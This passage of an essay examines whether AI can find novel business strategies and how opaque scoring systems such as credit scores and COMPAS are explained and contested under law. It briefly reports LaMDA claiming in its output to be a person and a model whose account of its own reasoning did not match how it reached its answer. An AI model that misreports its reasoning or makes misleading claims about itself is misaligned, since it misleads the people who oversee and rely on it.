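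The Wright brothers had studied the earlier failures closely, and they divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, whereas the Wrights watched how birds position their wings in a turn. When they found that the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had overestimated lift, they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who simply matched their beliefs to the published evidence would have sided with Kelvin.

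Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell such a belief from a delusion in advance. The evidence was also less one-sided than they suggest. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before the one that killed him, and in 1896 Langley flew an unpiloted steam-powered aircraft more than half a mile. Someone who gave more weight to these flights than to the ostrich could have agreed with the Wrights from existing data alone. The brothers were better than LeConte at judging which data mattered, and the example does not rule out a machine doing the same.

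*Mean Articulation Machines* similarly argues that language models tend to filter out unusual ideas, because they favour patterns that were common in their training text and rarely select improbable ones. But an unusual plan can be described in ordinary words. Airbnb proposed that people rent out an air mattress in their flat to strangers, and several investors turned the company down in 2008. Language models tend towards conventional answers, but how strongly they do so depends on the prompt and can be measured.

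### Machines that produce their own data

The strongest reply to Felin and Holweg is that many AI systems are not limited to past data. AlphaZero generated its own data by playing against itself, and researchers extracted concepts from it that seemed new even to grandmasters. Its training resembled the Wrights' wind tunnel work, in which they measured the result of each variation and used it to choose the next. Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model cannot solve new problems is also harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

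Language models can also combine and criticise theories. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) gave GPT-4 the plan of an imaginary business school and asked it to play devil's advocate. The school had received $1 billion and wanted to specialise in technology and entrepreneurship. GPT-4 produced 15 objections, including that courses built around current trends would soon be out of date. An expert could have raised the same objections, but a junior employee might hesitate to put them to the chief executive.

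Feedback comes much more slowly in business than in chess. A plan may take years to succeed or fail, and the firm never finds out how the plans it rejected would have done. A machine that learns from feedback can therefore move beyond past strategies only as fast as a company can try new ones.

### Good plans, new plans and profitable plans

Most experiments on AI and strategy measure how good a plan looks to a reader. Csaszar and colleagues took ten of the 309 business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator, five that it had accepted and five that it had rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They also corrected the spelling and grammar of the originals, so that the AI versions would not be rated higher for that alone. Then 250 people with investment experience rated the ten plans, seeing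 either the human or the AI version of each without knowing which it was.

The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher. Evaluators recommended accepting 57% of the human plans and about 62% of the AI ones. The AI's whole advantage in the scores came from the plans that the accelerator had rejected, while on the accepted ones AI and entrepreneurs did equally well. The 2,500 ratings cover only ten problems. People had identified all ten, and for many start-ups identifying the problem is the original part of the work.

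In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues had a language model score 138 plans from a start-up competition that investors had already judged. The model's scores had an overall correlation of 0.52 with the investors' scores. The correlation was 0.57 for the financial plans but lowest, at 0.21, for innovation, the quality most relevant to finding what rivals have missed. Perhaps investors also disagree with each other about what is innovative, in which case no model could match them closely. Matching investors' judgments is also a doubtful goal for anyone seeking what others have missed, as investors' early rejections of Airbnb show.

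*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and human experts ranked business models in two studies, with 60 in each. AI had generated one set, and people had entered the other in a competition. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble the experts'. But as with Hill and Blair's panel of military systems, combining evaluations does not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for familiar plans.

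In *The Crowdless Future?* (2024), Léonard Boussioux and colleagues measured novelty separately from value. They collected ideas for businesses that would reuse materials and reduce waste, some from an open contest with 125 entrants and others by prompting a language model. Then 300 evaluators each rated 13 of 234 ideas. They rated the human ideas as more novel, both on average and among the most novel ideas, but gave those made with AI higher ratings for financial value and overall quality. The AI ideas improved when the researchers told the model to make each answer different from the previous ones.

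*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a similar gain in rated quality from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble. In the experiment, 776 professionals worked on real product-development problems. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Expert judges rated the proposals, so the experiment did not test whether the products would sell.

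Only trials that follow companies over time can show effects on business results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser they could consult on WhatsApp. Over five months, the AI adviser had no effect on average revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues suggested that the struggling entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. In the accelerator study, by contrast, AI helped the weaker plans most, so a better-looking plan does not reliably predict better results.

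*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, reports a larger effect from a trial of 515 start-ups. The researchers showed a random half of the start-ups case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others, though a few very successful firms can strongly affect an average like this. They benefited from learning what other companies had already done, so the trial is evidence that catching up raises revenue, but it doesn't show that AI finds what competitors have missed.

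### How learning can settle on the familiar

If AI advisers improve, companies might eventually let them choose their whole strategy. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in Strategy Science, mathematically models what would happen if every firm in a market did so.

Each firm's AI has a list of business models, which may contain trillions of entries, including combinations nobody has ever tried. It also has a list of results it can record and a set of theories about how its choices lead to results. The model calls all of this the AI's frame. In each period the AI forecasts how well every option would do over a fixed number of periods, picks the best and observes what happens. It then adjusts its confidence in each theory:

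new weight = old weight × probability the theory gave to the result / total of these products for all theories

The AI sees results only for the business models it chooses. Its forecasts for those eventually become nearly perfect, but its forecasts for the others may stay wrong forever. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because nothing that happens contradicts what each firm expects.

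The paper illustrates this with two firms that sell the same product. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units. Each firm can make 22.5, 30 or 45 units, with these profits:

| Firm's output | Rival makes 22.5 | Rival makes 30 | Rival makes 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 1,013 | 844 | 506 |
| 30 | 1,125 | 900 | 450 |
| 45 | 1,013 | 675 | 0 |

If both firms hold back and make 22.5 units, they earn 1,013 each, but either could earn more by switching to 30. Suppose both AIs start out expecting a profit of 837 from 22.5 units, 778 from 30 and 534 from 45. Both choose 22.5, and the price is 55. They observe the correct price 90% of the time and one of five wrong prices, which add up to 155, the rest of the time (2% each). The price they learn to expect is therefore

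0.9 × 55 + 0.02 × 155 = 52.6

and the profit they expect is (52.6 − 10) × 22.5 = 958.5. This is better than they had hoped, so they have no reason to try anything else. They still think that 30 units would bring in 778. Allowing for the same observation errors, the true figure is 1,080 as long as the rival makes 22.5. Profits stay high without any agreement or threat between the firms, and customers pay 55 when the price would be 40 if both made 30 units.

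High profits are not inevitable, however, because the AIs stick with the output that looked best at the start unless its actual profit falls below what they expect from another. If they had begun by expecting a price of 47.5 or 40 for 30 units, they would have forecast a profit of 947 and chosen to produce 30. They would then have learned that 30 units bring in about 882. Since that still beats the 837 they expect from 22.5 units, they would never have discovered that both would earn more by producing less.

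This differs from Felin and Holweg's worry about imitation. The AIs can come up with business models that nobody has used, and may try many of them early on. They stop because what they already do works as expected. People can get stuck in the same way, as the paper acknowledges. A stuck firm can also keep launching new products, so outsiders may not notice that its strategy has stopped changing.

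### One new option, and why a manager might not add it

A manager can restart the process by adding a business model that was missing from the AI's list. The AI gives it a starting forecast and resumes learning. If the firm tries the new business model, rivals may see results that their own AIs had no category for, and those AIs have to adjust too. The market eventually settles again, possibly somewhere better. But if the starting forecast is low, the firm won't try the new business model unless someone overrules the AI.

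The paper also asks when it would pay a manager to look for such an option, in this case one that cuts costs. In slightly simplified form, the search is worthwhile if

p × δᵈ × (2w − 1) × s / (1 − δ) > K + p × (1 − δᵈ) × V

Here p is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the yearly saving, δ is what a dollar next year is worth today, and d is how many years the market takes to settle. In addition, w is the probability that it settles without a price war, K is the cost of the search and of any retaliation, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

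Suppose p is 0.5, δ is 0.95, d is 2, w is 0.8, s is $20 million and K is $20 million. The left side is then $108 million. If the existing business is worth $1 billion, the right side is $69 million and the manager should go ahead. At a more successful firm, whose existing business is worth $2 billion, the right side is $118 million and the manager should turn down the same opportunity.

This result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that a firm with a new business model earns no profit until the market settles. If the $2 billion firm kept half its usual profit during those two years, the right side would fall to $69 million and the search would be worthwhile. A price war would be a more realistic reason for caution, since very profitable firms have more to lose from one. But the formula sets that loss equal to the value of the savings, however profitable the firm was before.

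### What the model builds in

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* is generous to AI in some ways. It assumes that a correct theory of the market is already among those the AI is considering, and that the AI updates its beliefs flawlessly. Other assumptions make it easier for firms to get stuck:

- The market always responds to the same set of business models in the same way. In real markets, new technologies and changing tastes upset forecasts that used to be right.
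- Each firm uses one business model at a time. A chain with 1,000 shops could try a new one in ten of them.
- The AI never tries an option it considers inferior just to check. Engineers often make learning systems do exactly this. In the two-firm example, occasional trials would reveal that 30 units is more profitable. Both firms would probably switch, and their profits would fall to 900 each, so customers would gain more from the experiment than the firms.
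- Only people can sense that the list of options is incomplete.

The paper supports the last assumption by citing gaps between human and machine abilities, but some of that evidence is out of date. It cites work from 2023 in which AI did much worse than people on abstract puzzles. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 97.5% on the original version. The 2023 gap is therefore no longer good evidence that machines cannot notice a way of doing business that a company has overlooked, although solving puzzles is a different task.

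The argument may not need this assumption. According to a footnote in the paper, a manager only has to know of options that her AI does not, rather than think in a way it cannot. A second AI that knew of different options could then fill the same role, if the company let it make changes. The researchers knew of no AI system that already chose a firm's whole strategy, so their model describes a possible future that nobody has yet observed.

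### Defending a plan without knowing where it came from

A language model's plan is usually easy to read, and a director can check the size of the market and whether the company can afford the plan, but she cannot see how the model arrived at it or whether it has given competitors the same advice. To estimate how likely competitors are to get the same plan, she could ask several models the question many times, worded as a competitor might word it, and count how often the plan appears. This would test novelty more directly than an investor's rating.

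*A time for monsters* (Faraj, Perez Torrents and colleagues, 2025) discusses how organisations should check what language models produce. It treats these models as machines for making analogies, and strategists have always relied on analogies. Some analogies are vivid but have no practical use. Comparing an airport to a network of water pipes is useful because it prompts planners to look for the narrow points where passengers back up.

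The most promising analogies connect distant fields, such as when engineers model computer security on the immune system. They are also the hardest to check, because few people know both fields well enough to tell an insight from nonsense. If language models give companies a novel concept, it may well come from such an analogy, since a good one groups cases that nobody had put together before.

As with Claude's addition, the model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer. Faraj and colleagues recommend "dialogical vetting", in which people who know the business repeatedly question an answer, compare it with their own experience, and prompt the model again. They also warn that it becomes unclear who is responsible when a person and a model develop a plan together. Their paper is conceptual, so it provides no evidence that vetting improves decisions.

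People who vet a plan against their own experience will tend to reject plans that contradict it. LeConte, for example, would have been well qualified to vet the Wright brothers' plans, and he would probably have rejected them. A manager who can't explain why an odd plan should work may still be able to defend a small trial of it by telling the board how much the trial will cost, what would count as success and when she will stop. She can't defend a merger or a new factory this way, because a company can't try either on a small scale, so for those she needs reasons that don't depend on the model.

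## Credit scores and public decisions: opacity inside institutions

Unlike a manager reading a chatbot's business plan, a customer cannot ignore a credit score that a company has used to reject her. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment that her credit standing was too poor. The woman, identified as CK in the court papers, asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result.

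The agency sent her a score that rated her credit as very good, and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. A Vienna court thought there were clear signs that the agency's information was untrue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's later judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The Vienna court had asked an expert what CK would need to understand the decision. The expert's list included her personal data (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone gets the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

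### What counts as an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated process alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a real right to an explanation, because people cannot contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a short and intelligible form. It also has to explain why the score it sent to CK differed from the one that lost her the contract.

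Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people could not learn from either why they were refused. But the agency cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse for saying nothing. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). If x is a person's data and f the scoring system, a program looks for altered data, x′, that

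minimise λ × (f(x′) − target score)² + distance between x and x′

With a large λ, the search finds the smallest change that would have produced the target score. The search only has to run the system many times, so it works even if nobody understands how the system reaches its scores.

A counterfactual can be true and still mislead. Suppose an applicant scores 54 and needs 60. The system adds 3 points for each year at the same address, 10 for living in the next district and 7 for being a man. Two more years at her address would have been enough, but so would living in the next district or being a man. A company that wanted to avoid a lawsuit would tell her only about the address, and she would not learn that the system gives men extra points.

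The ruling on trade secrets provides a partial safeguard. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a company's secrets, but the judges held that the GDPR forbids such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. A regulator with the formula could test the effect of every change, including a change of sex. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court must still decide the dispute.

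The EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right also covers decisions that an official made based on a system's output, whereas the GDPR's right is limited to solely automated decisions.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act starts to apply to credit decisions. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, including those for credit assessment, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Article 86 is not in the list of exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so on paper the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But *The AI Act Implementation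 Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. For now, the GDPR is a safer basis for requesting an explanation.

### A secret that two facts could match

Secrecy was probably the most important of Burrell's three sources of opacity in CK's case, because the expert's list of factors, values and ranges sounds like a points table that a clerk could have used by hand.

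COMPAS, a score that courts in several US states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is the best-documented case of this kind. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a 137-item questionnaire on subjects such as a defendant's criminal record, friends and housing, and treats its scoring formula as a trade secret. In 2016 Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had sentenced to six years in prison, argued that he could not challenge a calculation he was not allowed to see. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal. It noted that he could check the answers that went into the score, and told courts to attach warnings to future scores. The judges in Loomis's case did not know the formula either, whereas a judge may see the secret in CK's case.

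Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested how much the secret formula was worth. They used the records of 7,214 people from Broward County, Florida, and fitted a simple equation to two facts about each person, age and the number of previous convictions:

chance of rearrest = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × age + c × convictions))

Here a, b and c are numbers that make the equation fit past cases. They then compared its predictions for the next two years with those of COMPAS and other methods:

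| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predict no rearrest | about 55% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Equation with two facts | 66.8% |
| Equation with seven facts | 66.6% |
| More flexible model with seven facts | 65.2% |

Groups of 20 online volunteers read a short description of each person in a sample of 1,000, then voted. The groups were right 67.0% of the time.

Equivant replied that COMPAS uses only six inputs for its risk score, and said the similar accuracy confirmed that the score works. If the company is right about the inputs, COMPAS may be nearly as simple as the model it was compared with, and opaque mainly because it is secret. Similar accuracy alone would not show this, since a complicated formula can also be no more accurate than a simple one.

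Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues disputed the finding about volunteers in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after each case whether they were right, which judges rarely learn. Without such feedback, or when reoffending was much rarer, volunteers often did worse than the algorithms. This objection does not affect the two-fact equation. All these methods may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict from such records. They also predict arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant.

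A separate dispute was about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores with later arrests in the same county:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

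ProPublica considered the score biased because Black people who stayed out of trouble were about twice as likely to get a bad rating. Northpointe considered it fair because a bad rating meant about the same for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these figures depend on each other. If p is the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of bad ratings that prove right, and m the share of rearrested people whom the score misses, then

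false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For Black defendants, this gives 0.514/0.486 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72, or about 45%. If v is the same for two groups but p differs, the false alarm rate, the miss rate or both must differ. Knowing the formula would not have removed this conflict.

ProPublica conducted its audit using only scores and public records, but a single prisoner cannot do the same. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in The New York Times in 2017 that Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole despite an excellent prison record, after an official answered one of the COMPAS questions about him incorrectly. He found the mistake but could not show how much it had affected his score.

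### Groups that the law does not recognise

COMPAS relied on familiar facts such as age, and so did CK's score, as far as the expert's list shows. Other systems can sort people into groups by patterns that match no legal or social category. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Wachter argues that discrimination law offers such groups little protection.

The law usually protects a list of characteristics, including sex, ethnicity, religion and disability. A company may not treat people worse because of one of these. It also may not apply a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it can justify the rule. Suppose a lender charges more to people who scroll quickly through its website. Scrolling speed is not on the list, so these people have no claim unless, say, most of them belong to one ethnic group.

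Wachter thinks the harm can still be similar. A person can scroll more slowly only if she knows that scrolling speed counts, and the cutoff may change when the company retrains its model. In practice she cannot change the characteristic, so Wachter calls it artificially immutable. There is also no social concept of a fast scroller, so the people affected cannot recognise each other. When American banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods, campaigners called it redlining, and the name helped them to fight it.

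One objection is that the law protects its listed groups because they have long been oppressed, and fast scrollers have not. Every lender has to distinguish between applicants, and protecting every group a model creates would make any distinction suspect. It might be more practical to require lenders to show that each kind of data they use is relevant to repaying a loan. This would protect people without anyone having to define their group.

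Some evidence suggests that institutions act on unfamiliar groupings. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Tobias Berg and colleagues (2020) studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay later. The shop considered traces that customers left on its website, such as their type of device, the time of day and whether they typed their names without capitals. On the scale used for the mugshot predictions, where guessing scores 0.5, predictions of who would not pay scored 0.696 using these traces, 0.683 using a conventional credit score and 0.736 using both.

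The city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, until it suspended the system in 2021. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and found that it used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people through a series of tests, so everyone who reaches the end of the same branch belongs to a group that no official had defined. But the journalists found that being young, a woman or a parent, or speaking poor Dutch, tended to raise a person's risk score, so much of the harm fell on groups that already had names.

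In both cases, the institution adopted a score rather than a concept. Anyone can describe "customers who type without capitals", so only the link to unpaid bills was new. The branches of Rotterdam's model may include new groupings, but an official who sees a ranking cannot state them or apply them to the next case. It is hard to know how many other institutions use such groupings, because they rarely publish their models.

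### Can machines take part in making categories?

A category has more influence once people talk about it and write it into rules. Phillips, Kalvapalle and Kennedy (2024) argue in *Beyond the Turing Test* that language models can now take part in this process, which they call category work. Their example of a human-made category is "endangered species". Somebody had to argue that the category exists, that particular animals belong in it, and that membership calls for action.

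They say a machine must be able to hold a conversation, produce new texts, and persuade people to accept its way of classifying things in order to take part. They think current models can do all of this. A model might also affect the categories people use without trying to persuade anyone, because it gives similar answers in thousands of conversations at once. For example, if it always sorted job applicants into "builders" and "maintainers", managers at many companies might begin to do the same.

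The essay's example of a machine that meets all three conditions is LaMDA, a Google language model that claimed in its output to be a person and convinced one of the company's engineers. This is weak evidence for new categories, because "person" is an old category and accepting the claim would only have added a new member to it. Google also rejected the engineer's conclusion and dismissed him in 2022, so the institution did not adopt the classification. Another of the essay's examples, a model that sorted about 450 million genetic variants into harmful and benign, also used existing categories.

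Phillips and colleagues say that two companion essays disagree with them, arguing that generative AI differs less from earlier technologies than they claim. Kennedy himself is cautious, writing in an article for Imperial College London that AI can already teach people categories that are new to them personally, but that AI as an innovator in its own right is still a long way off.

### Institutions have always managed opacity

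The philosopher Eric Schliesser doubts that AI creates a new kind of problem for governments. His *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) starts from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 observation that the ruler of a nation, unlike the head of a household, cannot see what everyone is doing, and so appoints officials. The ruler cannot watch all the officials either, and so adds inspectors to monitor them and a census to make the population easier to see. The same problem then recurs because the ruler cannot follow the methods of the inspectors and statisticians.

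The same happens in companies, where checking the quality of a product can cost as much as making it. Schliesser attributes much of the growth of government since the eighteenth century to this process. He concludes that AI will make real experts more valuable, because somebody has to check its answers, although the experts may not be the ones who profit.

In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) argues that language models intensify the process. They replace steps that people could follow, and organisations then redesign their work around them. Many of the procedures that disappear, such as having a second official check a file, were ways of controlling opacity. People may also lose the skills they need to notice and repair failures.

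Schliesser's main worry is that those failures will be hard to learn from. After a plane crash, investigators read the flight recorders and may reassemble the wreckage. Language models, he says, have no equivalent of a flight recorder. When one contributes to a disaster, investigators can find the output that did the damage, but may not be able to tell what in the prompt or inside the model produced it.

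This is partly right, since even a model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong, as the experiment with Claude's addition showed. But investigators who have the prompt and the same version of the model can run it a thousand times, changing one sentence at a time, while crash investigators can't repeat a crash. The obstacle may again be secrecy. A commenter on Schliesser's post, who works in operations research, points out that AI companies can change their products without warning users, so the version that failed may no longer be available.

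Schliesser also says that no institution for managing such side effects exists or is on the horizon, which is too strong a claim for Europe. The amended AI Act (on EUR-Lex) allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to explain their systems and keep the relevant data. It also requires providers of high-risk systems that the office supervises to report serious incidents. But the office's powers don't cover every system, and there are exceptions for some systems that banks and police forces provide.

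### Are human experts any easier to follow?

Another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, objects that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert, whose reasoning is also hidden. Schliesser agrees, and treats the similarity as part of his argument. A patient doesn't know how a doctor reached a diagnosis, and the doctor may not fully know either. In one experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

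D. S. Battistoli replies in the same discussion that human organisations can be audited afterwards. A ruler can send somebody to question officials and read their files to learn why they did something, but Battistoli argues that no auditor can find out how a language model produced its output. Battistoli's example, a recruitment system at Amazon that marked down applicants whose CVs suggested they were women, only partly supports this argument. Amazon's staff did find out what the system was responding to, but they could not repair it reliably and abandoned it.

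This reply also depends on audits of human organisations working better than they do. From 1999 the UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers for losses that appeared in its accounting software, Horizon. The software used no machine learning, and engineers knew of faults in it, but the Post Office insisted it was reliable. It took until 2019 for a court to find that the faults could have caused the losses.

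An auditor can still learn things from people that no scoring model provides. Officials leave memos written before anyone knew there would be an inquiry, and investigators can question them separately under oath and compare their accounts. Other evidence is easier to get from a model. Anyone with access to COMPAS could change only a defendant's age and get a new risk score in a few seconds. A judge asked to sentence the same man again with only his age changed would remember him, so an auditor couldn't trust the answer.
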